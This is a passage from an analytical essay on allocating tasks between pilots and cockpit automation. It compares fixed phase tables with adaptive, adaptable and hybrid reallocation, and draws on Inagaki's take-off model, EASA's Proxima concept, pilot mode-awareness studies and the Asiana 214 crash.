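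### Where a phase table falls short

Critics of predefined patterns can take much of their evidence from Billings himself. He argues for keeping people in the cockpit because weather and equipment produce situations that designers did not foresee. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically in cruise, and the aircraft lost all three hydraulic systems that powered its flight controls. It crashed as the crew tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people on board died. Investigators praised the crew and found in simulations that the damaged aircraft could still fly but could not have landed successfully.

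If designers could not foresee such a failure, they could not have written a pattern for it. But a dynamic pattern would hardly have helped, because neither the pilots nor an autopilot could use the normal flight controls without hydraulic power. The accident shows that a table will have gaps, but not that reallocating tasks in real time would fill them. In Inagaki's more ordinary example, the controller sent the crew to a runway without equipment for automatic landings. They were still in the approach phase, but their planned division of tasks no longer worked.

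Testing the table beforehand does not remove this problem. Billings points out that certification flights include failures airline crews are unlikely to meet, but cover only some of the possible conditions, failures and pilots. He doubts that anyone will ever know conclusively whether the sample is representative.

The phase of flight is also only a rough guide to how busy the crew are. The automation has the same two tasks in a quiet descent as in one where the controller switches the aircraft to a parallel runway at the last moment. Field studies that Billings cites suggested that automation reduced workload when workload was already low and increased it in climbs and particularly in descents. Wiener called this kind of automation "clumsy". Much of the extra work came from reprogramming the flight management system, the computer that stores and follows the route.

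A fixed table can also leave a task with the automation for a very long time. In the example, the pilot never sets the thrust in a normal flight. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman, quoted by Prinzel, warned that automating a task for long periods demands more of operators as monitors, because they still have to step in if the automation fails. Billings described crews on long flights over water who spend hours watching three navigation systems agree to within a fraction of a mile. Soviet scientists had told of cosmonauts who became intolerant of routine tasks on long missions and did them badly, but still responded well to new and demanding ones.

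Supporters of adaptive automation hope to reduce such problems by changing the pattern before the operator loses awareness. In a research letter for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins note that researchers have discussed adaptive automation as a promising remedy for this loss, which often arises in highly automated systems.

### More patterns, manual periods and disconnection

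Defenders of the table can add patterns to it. A "late runway change" column could give the automation the control surfaces as well as the flaps and thrust, so that the pilot has time to deal with the new route. The captain would select it with a standard call, and crews would train for it. Designers could also revise the table as airlines report situations it does not cover. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* finds that by the early 1980s, nuclear researchers already saw allocation as a problem to revisit repeatedly. A revised table is still predefined if the designers finish it before the flight.

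Every new column makes the table harder to learn. Six patterns that can follow one another in any order allow up to 30 different changes from one pattern to another. The table was meant to let crews recognise a departure from it, and at some point they would no longer know it well enough to do so. Revision also comes too late to help the first crew that encounters a gap in the table.

Scheduled manual periods deal more directly with tasks that stay automated for too long. The table might give the pilot control of thrust for 20 minutes in every two hours of cruise. Everyone would know about the change beforehand, and the crew could practise a task they might suddenly have to take over. The idea fits Billings's advice that control automation should help most when workload is highest and somewhat less when it is lowest, and that pilots on long flights may need more to do.

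Billings also insisted that the work be meaningful. Setting the thrust by hand has an obvious purpose if the pilot may need to do it after a failure, whereas pressing a button every ten minutes to prove one is awake does not. The schedule would need to let the crew postpone a manual period in bad weather or while handling a fault. Experiments on returning tasks to operators would have to determine the length and spacing of the periods, since the principle does not specify them.

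Defenders can let the operator disconnect the automation in situations that no column covers. This leaves the empty pattern, in which the pilot has all four tasks, and the manufacturer can describe and test it like any other pattern. Disconnection also preserves the pilot's authority, which Billings would limit only for truly compelling reasons.

However, a pilot who disconnects the automation may take over an aircraft that is already close to going out of control. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its four engines lost power. The autopilot could not use the rudder and kept correcting with the other controls, which hid how close the aircraft was to this point. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control. The captain had the authority he needed, but he had not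 monitored the instruments properly and did not know what the autopilot had been compensating for.

Disconnection also doesn't help a pilot who is too busy, because it adds work. Even selecting a prepared column takes some attention. Rouse thought the system would probably have to start the change then, because the person who needs help is already overloaded. A table could include an automatic trigger, but it would have to be something pilots can observe, such as the aircraft's height, rather than a hidden estimate of their workload.

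Defenders of predefined patterns must show that the patterns they foresee, with manual control as the fallback, cover what happens in operation. Airlines could test this by recording when and why crews depart from the table, and how busy they are at the time. Rare departures that crews handle safely by hand would support a predefined pattern. The pattern would be inadequate if crews regularly needed a division of tasks that was not in the table at times when they could not do everything themselves.

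## The case for changing the pattern during operation

Supporters of a dynamic pattern assume that the demands on an operator vary with traffic, weather, faults and fatigue, so a division of tasks that suits one moment can fail at another. A pilot in quiet cruise can easily handle the radio and the route while watching the instruments. The same pilot may be unable to do all of this while flying an approach by hand after the autopilot has failed. Supporters expect operators to meet such situations regularly.

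*Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* used a driving simulator to compare two fixed settings of steering gain, which determines how far a car turns for a given turn of the wheel. On straight roads, drivers found the high setting more effortful and kept to their lane less well with it. The low setting was worse in curves, so neither suited the whole route. Changing steering gain does not reallocate tasks, but a fixed division of tasks could also suit some conditions and not others.

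Supporters disagree about whether the system should start a reallocation (adaptive automation), the operator should (adaptable automation), or the two should share the decision (a hybrid).

### What triggers a change by the system

A designer of adaptive automation has to choose what triggers a change and what the change is. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) treat these as separate choices in *Toward a characterization of adaptive systems*. For example, when a pilot's heart rate rises, the system could take over the radio or only postpone a routine message. Inagaki groups triggers by whether they rely on critical events, measurements of the operator, or models of the operator.

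With a critical-event trigger, the system changes the pattern when an event on a prepared list occurs, such as an engine fire or a missile attack. It senses the state of the machine and its surroundings, and the designer assumes that such an event will overload the operator. The system may then act without asking, prepare everything and wait for the operator's approval, or take over only the less important tasks so that the operator can concentrate on the rest. Aegis, a combat system for warships, has several kinds of mode. In one, weapon delivery is automatic, but a person has to press the fire button. In another, the ship defends itself without anyone's intervention, because a person might not react in time.

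Event triggers are the easiest to build because nobody has to infer the operator's mental state. They go wrong because an event is only a rough sign of workload. One pilot may cope well with an engine fire that overwhelms another, but the system will take tasks from both. It will also do nothing for a pilot who is struggling with something that isn't on its list of trigger events. Where operators can observe the event themselves, a pattern that changes this way still counts as predefined under the test suggested earlier, so supporters of phase tables could accept critical events more easily than other triggers.

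A performance trigger compares the operator's performance with a set standard. For instance, if a pilot drifts too far from the flight path, the system might take over the radio. Performance matters in itself, but the trigger tends to come late because performance drops after the operator already needs help. Operators can also maintain their performance on the main task for some time by working harder and neglecting tasks they consider less critical. A system that monitored only the main task would not detect a problem until they could no longer do this.

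Kaber and Riley found a partial remedy in 1999. In Inagaki's account of their experiment, the operator had a main task and a secondary one. The system treated a decline on the secondary task as an early warning and helped with the main task, which proved beneficial. But *Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis, finds that opaque or badly timed switching based on performance can erode trust, narrow operators' attention and make it harder for them to retain their skills.

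### Reading the operator's body

Physiological triggers use signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). Sensors can collect these continuously, even from a supervisor who touches nothing for an hour. They may also detect strain before it affects performance. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, cites a simulated-flight study in which pilots' physiology changed with fatigue while their performance stayed relatively stable.

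Signals are hard to interpret. Vogl, of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, points out that the same reading may come from workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or extra effort that is keeping performance up. It may also come from head movement, a change in the light or a loose electrode. Adding sensors does not necessarily help, because several of them may change together for the same irrelevant reason, and the system may treat their agreement as confirmation. Comparing each pilot with a personal baseline can also mislead, because a system that keeps updating the baseline during a long flight may gradually treat a tired pilot's readings as normal.

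A sensitive trigger can also act too often. Vogl reports a 2013 comparison by Lagu, Landry and Yoo in which heart-rate triggers caused more reallocations than performance triggers, while the benefits varied by task. Unnecessary reallocations give the operator more to monitor, so the number of reallocations is a poor measure of success.

Even with a correct reading, a designer would not necessarily know what to do. Vogl says a designer has to support four separate claims: that the measurement is sound, that it identifies the operator's state, that this state makes a specific error likely, and that the proposed intervention would reduce the risk. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Vogl allows designers to skip the second claim if they can show that the measurements predict the error directly.

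Vogl applies this to an invented example of good adaptive automation, in which a pilot flies an instrument approach by hand and is about to pick up the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. A minute beforehand, the pilot's readings are somewhat raised, but the flying is accurate and the radio replies are prompt. The system does nothing, since some effort is normal at this point. Then the pilot's gaze narrows, the replies slow down and the aircraft starts to drift sideways. The system cannot tell fatigue from high workload, but it predicts that the aircraft will stray too far from the centreline, so it postpones a routine reminder until the aircraft is on the beam. It takes no task from the pilot and leaves the allocation pattern unchanged, because a forecast of trouble is not evidence that a handover would help.

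Experiments with physiological triggers have given encouraging results. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain signals to trigger assistance in a realistic simulation of air traffic control. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes research that varied controllers' assistance in this way and found that they performed better when the adaptive automation was on. These results suggest that the method can work in a controlled setting, but they do not show that a trigger developed for one group and task will work for other people on an ordinary shift.

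### Predicting workload from a model

A system can also predict the operator's workload from a model of how people work, and Inagaki describes several kinds. An intent model compares the pilot's actions with a library of scripts. If none fits, it searches for a plan that would explain the actions and serve a known goal, and if it finds none, it flags a possible error. A queueing model represents the pilot as handling a queue of events in the aircraft's systems one at a time, with a large flight path error moved to the front. A resource model predicts that two tasks will interfere when they draw on the same mental capacity, so a pilot can listen to a controller while steering but will struggle to listen while reading a checklist aloud.

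With a good model, the system could take over a task before the overload begins, which is rarely possible with a performance trigger. But real operators differ from the model and from one another. Inagaki notes that a rule designed for an average operator may suit nobody, because some people have spare capacity when others are already at their limit. Measurement triggers that use a common threshold have the same problem. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites work by Wilson and Russell suggesting that adjusting the automation to the individual could bring more benefit than using group averages.

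### Inagaki's rejected take-off

Inagaki argues for letting a machine make decisions that leave a person too little time, and his argument does not depend on measuring workload. His main case is an engine failure during take-off. Before each take-off, the crew know the decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway, the weather and other factors. If an engine fails below V1, they should reject the take-off and stop. If it fails at or above V1, they should continue, climb away and return for an emergency landing.

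The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. A pilot who is unsure may hesitate while the aircraft continues to accelerate.

Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this decision. In the model, sensors can give false alerts, pilots can misjudge the situation or be unable to decide, and wrong or late decisions cause losses that depend on the circumstances. He then compared the expected loss (the average over many alerts) when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides.

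A simpler version with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. Suppose one alert in ten is false, the computer rejects the take-off at every alert below V1, and each unnecessary rejection means a loss of 10 units. The computer's average loss is then 1 unit per alert. Suppose the pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates over one alert in ten. The loss from hesitating is 2 units far below V1, where plenty of runway remains, and 100 units almost at V1, where the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway.

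| Speed at the alert | Average loss if the computer decides | Average loss if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Almost at V1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide close to it. The two do equally well at the speed where hesitating causes a loss of 10 units. The better choice also depends on how often the pilot hesitates. A pilot who hesitated over only one alert in 200 would lose an average of 0.5 units near V1, and so should decide even there.

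Inagaki's full model leads to a similar conclusion. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the situation. Inagaki concluded that neither full automation nor permanent human authority is right for this decision.

Inagaki also examined whether a better display could let the pilot keep authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki proposed displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. Using a model, he showed that pilots would need this kind of help to decide at all speeds. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority passed between the pilot and the computer.

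The case is a strong argument against the rule that a person must always have the final say, but a weaker one for a dynamic pattern. Pilots know V1 and can see their speed, so a designer could specify in advance that the computer decides within a certain margin of V1, and crews could train for this. That would be a predefined pattern with machine authority. Only the speeds in between, where the answer depends on the situation, might need a more flexible pattern.

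Inagaki gives another example in which the automation would act without overruling anyone. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a ground warning and immediately tried to climb, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki suggests that the automation could retract the brakes itself when a pilot applies maximum thrust, because it is hard to imagine anyone wanting both at once. The task would pass to the automation for that moment, to carry out what the pilot was evidently trying to do.

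Not asking for approval also saved time in a simulation of a nuclear emergency. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled the response to a ruptured steam generator tube at levels 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Level 6, at which the operator can veto an action within a limited time, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the automation acts first and then informs the operator, was best for workload. Level 5, which requires the operator's approval, was best on neither measure. The operators were part of the computer model, so the result shows how much time and effort approval can take but not how well real operators would catch a wrong action.

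Inagaki acknowledges that computers fail too, through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer has authority to change the pattern, the operator may have to watch it constantly for mistakes, on top of the original work. This monitoring may add back part of the workload that adaptive automation removes.

### Delegation and the playbook

Supporters of adaptable automation want the operator to hand over tasks as a manager delegates to staff. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out the idea in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They argue that delegation avoids many of the problems of both static and adaptive automation, and that flexible automation under the operator's control can improve situation awareness, balance workload and raise performance.

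The operator delegates through an interface that contains a model of the work as a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. The operator and the automation must share this model so that an instruction refers to the same tasks for both. The operator can then delegate at whatever level is convenient, either handing over a whole job with one instruction or specifying how to do part of it.

Miller and Parasuraman compare this to a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and each player knows what it requires. The players still decide how to carry it out within the limits the coach has set. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft. For example, an operator might call a play named "search the valley", which includes flying there, choosing a search path, operating the camera and reporting what it shows. If time allows, the operator could also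 require the aircraft to stay east of the river, or could control the camera themselves.

Calling the play changes the allocation pattern. If the operator had been doing all four tasks, one instruction would pass them all to the automation. Miller and Parasuraman redefine the level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to tasks. Their description is fuller than EASA's allocation pattern because it includes what each party may decide as well as which tasks it holds.

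An operator who delegates a task knows that it has been reallocated and why, and no system has to infer from a pilot's heart rate whether the pilot wants help. An operator can also use information that no sensor provides, such as an air traffic controller's tone of voice that suggests a coming runway change.

Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues built an interface for pilots who each supervised several uncrewed aircraft. It let them switch among four control modes during a mission, from manual control to plays. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes the results as promising, but the participants wanted more flexibility, including the ability to use several modes within one task.

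### The work of deciding

A problem with delegation is that people who need help are already overloaded, as Rouse pointed out. He argued in 1988 that a pilot who had time to instruct the automation and check on it could probably do the task without much help.

Defenders of delegation can answer that a play keeps the instruction short. Handing over navigation, the radio and the landing gear separately would take a pilot three decisions, while calling a prepared "approach" play would take only one. A pilot who expects a difficult approach can also delegate early, for example by handing over the radio before the descent, when there is still time to check that the automation has registered the instruction correctly.

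Planning ahead works only when the operator can see the busy period coming. Inagaki summarises a 1994 experiment by Harris, Goernert and colleagues, which found that leaving the decision to the operator might be less beneficial than leaving it to the computer when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. In a related experiment the year before, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

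Two other early experiments favoured letting the operator control the automation. In 1991 Hancock, Arthur and Caird gave people several tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. The participants either did everything by hand, had the tracking automated, or chose when to automate it. They managed the resources most efficiently when they could choose. This result favours adaptable automation over a fixed division, but it does not show that operators choose better than a system would, because the system never chose. In 1993 Hilburn and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing automation that waited for approval with automation that started by itself, and found a slight disadvantage for the latter.

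The four experiments suggest that the best initiator depends on how suddenly the workload changes and how alert the operator is. They are a poor basis for a general rule because they used laboratory tasks and not all the differences were large. They do show that the objection has merit when workload rises suddenly, which is the situation Rouse described.

With adaptive automation, the person and the computer still have to coordinate. Greenstein and Revesman compared two ways for them to avoid getting in each other's way. In one, the operator told the computer what they planned to do, which gave a precise understanding and good situation awareness but could add to the workload. In the other, the computer predicted the operator's actions from a model. This needed no extra effort but, as Inagaki points out, could surprise the operator if the model was wrong. For example, a pilot whose system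 silently takes over the radio does not have to ask it to, but may then spend time finding out why the controller's last call has already been answered.

### Sharing the decision

A hybrid is meant to combine the speed of a system that acts by itself with the operator's knowledge of the situation. In one version, the system proposes a reallocation and waits for consent, as it does before critical actions in the TNO template for naval boats. In another, it reallocates by default and the operator can reverse the change. Waiting for consent protects the operator from unwanted changes but fails if the operator is too busy to answer. Reallocating by default still works then, but a busy operator may not notice that the change was wrong.

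Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, tested a hybrid scheme in a simulation of robotic arm control. The system chose the level of automation, and operators could override its choice when they felt the need and had the time. The team compared this scheme with fixed allocation, adaptive allocation (the system makes the changes) and adaptable allocation (the operator makes them).

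In routine scenarios, the hybrid improved performance and reduced workload, and the operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive arrangements. But Li and colleagues attributed these benefits mainly to the operators' excessive use of high levels of automation. The hybrid may have done well because the machine did more of the work, rather than because the person and the system made better decisions together. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare arrangements in which the automation did the same amount of work. Relying heavily on automation is also most likely to help in routine scenarios, and an operator who relies on it just as heavily when it fails may be out of the loop.

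Reviewing proposals also takes up the operator's attention. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* summarises work by Cummings and colleagues in which an automated planner revised the plan for a group of uncrewed vehicles at three increasing rates. Rapid replanning could overload the operator and make the system perform worse. A hybrid that asked for consent to every small reallocation might have the same effect. Designers could limit requests to changes with serious consequences, or let the operator approve certain handovers in advance.

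An override also has to work as the operator expects. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the landing. He knew the autopilot was in this mode but kept trying to descend without following the procedure for cancelling it. The autopilot countered his inputs with stronger ones to climb, and he pushed harder. The aircraft crashed even though he had the authority to override the automation and was trying to do so. *Teaming with Technology* finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and brings moderate gains in performance and safety. It also finds that trust is healthier when events or the operator's state trigger the changes, the system makes the changes clear, and the operator can override them quickly.

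An operator can't use an override when the available time is shorter than their reaction time. In Inagaki's take-off case, a computer that proposed stopping and waited two seconds for an answer would have used up the time it was supposed to save. Hybrids suit decisions that allow at least several seconds, such as who should answer the radio.

### Proxima over Frankfurt

EASA's imaginary co-pilot Proxima shows what a dynamic pattern could look like in a cockpit. In the Frankfurt scenario, a failure disconnects the autopilot and the single pilot has to fly the approach by hand. EASA describes what Proxima could do to help but does not set out the handovers step by step.

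EASA names four groups of work for Proxima: configuring the aircraft (including the landing gear), navigation, communication and dealing with failures. These can serve as the allocation scheme here, because the use case does not list one. The sequence below illustrates how Proxima's pattern might change.

| Moment | Proxima holds | The pilot holds |
|---|---|---|
| Descent before the failure | Nothing | Configuration, navigation, communication, failures |
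| The autopilot disconnects | Failures | Configuration, navigation, communication |
| The controller changes the route | Failures, navigation, communication | Configuration |
| Final approach | Failures, navigation, configuration | Communication |

The pattern changes three times. At the second change, two tasks pass to Proxima together, and at the third, the pilot takes back the radio while Proxima takes on the landing gear. The reallocated tasks all come from the same four, so the scheme does not change. Flying by hand is outside this scheme, and the pilot keeps it however busy the approach becomes. With a predefined pattern, the designer would have had to foresee both the failure and the change of route, and write a column for each.

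The allocation in this table could arise under any of the three views about who should decide. Proxima could take navigation and the radio when it detects that the pilot is overloaded. EASA lists possible inputs for detecting this, such as eye movements, grip strength, sweat, heart activity and brain activity, all of which raise the problems of interpretation that Vogl describes. The pilot could instead say "take the radio", since Proxima understands speech. Or Proxima could offer to take it and wait for an answer.

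EASA leaves both possibilities open. In its objective for Level 2B, it asks applicants to design a system that can "modify and/or to accept the modification of" the allocation pattern. Read literally, "and/or" would allow a system that only accepts the pilot's changes. The pilot acts first in both of EASA's specific examples, handing over communication in one and asking for a check while busy on the radio in the other. But EASA also calls for a system that adjusts the allocation in real time, and it gives this ability as part of its reason for placing Proxima at Level 2B.

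The guidance restricts how such a system may use its authority. The pilot oversees Proxima's decisions and actions and can override them. If procedures require a second person to validate a decision, the system must ask the pilot for a cross-check. EASA also wants the crew to know before an automated system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs, but it leaves open whether they must acknowledge the message. These provisions most closely resemble a hybrid in which the system may act first and the pilot can reverse its actions.

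Some of the decision belongs to designers and airlines rather than to the people on board. EASA expects designers to define the roles and tasks during development, and it wants airlines to be able to tailor the system to their operations. An airline might therefore let Proxima take over the radio without asking but require it to get consent for the landing gear.

This does not settle what happens when the pilot cannot take part. EASA expects Proxima to detect an incapacitated pilot and adapt its support. Only the system can start a reallocation in that situation, and the pilot's right to override it offers no protection if Proxima misclassifies a silent, concentrating pilot as incapacitated.

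## Whether operators know which tasks the automation holds

Proxima changes its pattern three times on the way into Frankfurt, and each change helps the pilot only if the pilot keeps track of it. People who share Billings's view expect operators to lose track, because every reallocation is another chance to be wrong about who is doing what, and the changes come when operators are busiest. Supporters of a dynamic pattern blame such mistakes on poor displays. They expect operators to keep up if the scheme is small and fixed and a display shows who has each task.

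### Two errors

Let P(t) again be the tasks the automation holds at time t, and let B(t) be the tasks the operator believes it holds. The operator knows the current pattern if B(t) matches P(t).

The first error occurs when a task is in B(t) but not in P(t). The task is formally assigned to the operator, but the operator believes the automation is doing it and leaves it alone, so nobody does it.

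The second error is to act on a task that is in P(t), so that a person and a machine work the same control. Usually the operator has forgotten, or never knew, that the automation has the task. But the error can also occur when the operator's belief is correct. The pilot at Nagoya knew which mode the autopilot was in and pushed against it anyway. *Boeing 747-428B*, an accident study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes a landing in which a pilot held back all four throttles while the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, pushed them toward take-off power. Two seconds before touchdown, one throttle slipped from the pilot's hand and went fully forward, and the aircraft left the runway.

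If the automation keeps a task when the operator touches the controls, the two may work against each other. Designers can prevent this by having the automation give up the task at a touch, but then an operator who does not notice the change may leave the task undone.

### What pilots knew about their automation

The best-known measurements come from the Boeing 737-300. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) first surveyed its pilots at one airline. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies (15%). About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they still did not understand. Of the pilots new to this kind of computerised cockpit, 54% agreed with the second statement, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown one before. The percentages are a poor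 guide to pilots in general, because few pilots responded and those whom the automation had surprised may have been more likely to.

The descriptions pilots sent in are more informative. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes the crew had not commanded. Most often, the aircraft was climbing or descending at a rate the pilot had set, which pushed the airspeed out of its permitted range. The automation then switched to another mode to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent could change sharply. The automation controlled the vertical path before and after the switch, so the allocation pattern stayed the same, but the pilots had lost track of how the automation was doing the task.

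Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers used events and questions during the flight to test whether pilots knew who or what was controlling the aircraft, which target values the automation was following, and what it would do next.

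Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle advances the thrust levers to take-off thrust, and below 64 knots it will advance them again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots it stops controlling them, and the pilot can position them by hand. So at 40 knots the pilot has to disconnect it to abandon the take-off. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. When prompted, three of the 16 realised what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back "just in case". One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

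| What the researchers tested | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the autothrottle, 16 did not mention it |
| Predicting the two main autothrottle indications during the take-off roll | 5 predicted both, 12 predicted one, 3 predicted neither |
| Recalling the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew it |
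| Getting out of the automatic approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The pilots' answers about take-off show how the second error could arise, but they only described what they would do. In an actual take-off, some might have felt the levers move and held them back. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would see the need to do this in time.

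A version of the first error did occur in the simulator. Pilots entered a new route, altitude or speed and then forgot to engage the mode that would follow it, so neither they nor the automation was carrying out the change. Five of the six trainees made this error, nine times in total. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made it, once each. Sarter and Woods suggested that the layout contributed, because pilots typed most of the data on one panel and engaged the mode on another.

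Experience helped less with unusual events. The two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks, and rejecting a take-off was not one of them. A pilot enters new targets on every flight but may go years without rejecting a take-off at low speed, so line flying gives little practice in the rarer changes.

At about 3,000 feet, the researchers also triggered a failure of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols disappeared from the pilot's main display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Removing a symbol is therefore an unreliable way to show that the automation has dropped a task.

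These results suggest that setting a pattern in advance is not enough to make it predictable. The 64-knot rule is a predefined pattern, since engineers wrote it beforehand and pilots can read their own airspeed, yet most of the pilots could not say what the autothrottle would do. The results don't favor a dynamic pattern either, because its operators would have to follow changes without a complete written rule to learn.

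### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a reallocation that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

The crew were making a visual approach in good weather and were too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. The aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel, so the automation started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. When he moved the levers, the autothrottle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

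The pilot took over two tasks from the automation within moments of each other. He deliberately took over the aircraft's pitch by disconnecting the autopilot, but he did not know that by moving the levers he had also taken over the airspeed. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but the pilot flying, the instructor monitoring him and the observer all missed it.

All three survived, and each told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the approach speed. This was a reasonable expectation, the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, because the 777 has a "wakeup" feature that engages the autothrottle when the airspeed stays below a minimum for one second. With the flaps set for this landing, the minimum was 8 knots below the reference landing speed. But wakeup does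 not work in HOLD, a mode Boeing had added so that pilots could adjust the thrust temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle, as they had to on older models. HOLD prevents the pilot and the autothrottle from moving the levers against each other, but it also allowed the Asiana approach to continue with neither the crew nor the autothrottle controlling the airspeed.

The engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. It was still at the correct speed of 137 knots at 500 feet, so for the first part of the descent the airspeed looked much as it would have if the autothrottle had been working. Somebody advanced the thrust levers 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots.

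The crew also came close to returning airspeed control to the autothrottle by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, the autothrottle resumes controlling airspeed if the autopilot and both flight directors are off. The crew turned off each flight director, but the two were never off at the same time. Some pilots informally switched them off and on again on other kinds of approach, although Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the practice.

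The trainee had apparently heard about the exception, but UPI's *NTSB* (2013), a news agency story on the investigation, reports that he thought the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold. Two pilots from his training class remembered an instructor, who had experienced this himself, warning them that it would not re-engage from hold. Cox adds that the company's manuals never included the warning. The training slides left out the exception, and the simulator exercise on wakeup did not show how HOLD could prevent it. Many other 777 pilots whom the investigators interviewed did not know about it. Informa Markets reports that those who did called it the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change.

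Supporters of adaptable automation argue that operators who start a reallocation know that it has happened. The Asiana pilot started this reallocation himself but did not know it had happened. The argument therefore holds only where the operator intends the handover, as when a pilot calls a play by name, and not where a control movement reassigns a task as a side effect.

The accident is harder to use as evidence for or against displays. The display was accurate, and three people failed to act on it. But it showed only the name of a mode, so the pilots had to work out which task was now theirs. The word HOLD does not refer to airspeed, and a pilot could even take it to mean that the automation was holding the speed. A message such as "airspeed: pilot", with a sound, might have worked better. One accident cannot confirm that, particularly as the NTSB also listed fatigue, inadequate supervision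 by the instructor and poor communication among the contributing factors.

### Accident figures and their limits

Two months after the crash, a joint working group of regulators, industry representatives and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, gave the FAA a broad review of cockpit automation. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) identifies mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents reviewed. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents and out of the loop in more than half.

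The group also had records from the Line Operations Safety Audit, a programme in which observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the observers' poor or marginal ratings for automation use, both during take-off and climb and during descent, approach and landing.

Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change, while others consider this a burden and a distraction. The observers noted that crews who announced and cross-checked their modes as required still became confused at times. Crews who avoided confusion worked out and discussed beforehand what the automation would do, in more depth than the procedures required. This finding favours a predefined pattern, because a crew can brief a change in advance only if they know the rule that produces it. With a dynamic pattern, they could discuss which tasks might move and what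 would probably trigger a change, but not the sequence of changes.

Pilots seem to learn much of this after their formal training. The group cites a 2011 Boeing survey in which 61% of pilots reported several difficulties with tasks on the flight management system in their first six months on a new type. Only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately. It took 62% of them three to twelve months of airline flying to become comfortable with the system. The pilots wanted more training in automation surprises and in moving between modes. If a fixed set of rules takes that long to learn, crews would probably need at least as long to learn a pattern that can also change outside those rules.

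The accident percentages do not measure how often operators lose track of a reallocation. A mode selection error can mean choosing the wrong mode, with no task reallocated. The percentages also exclude flights on which the same mode changes occurred and the crew kept track of them. Without a count of those changes, nobody can calculate the risk of an error per change.

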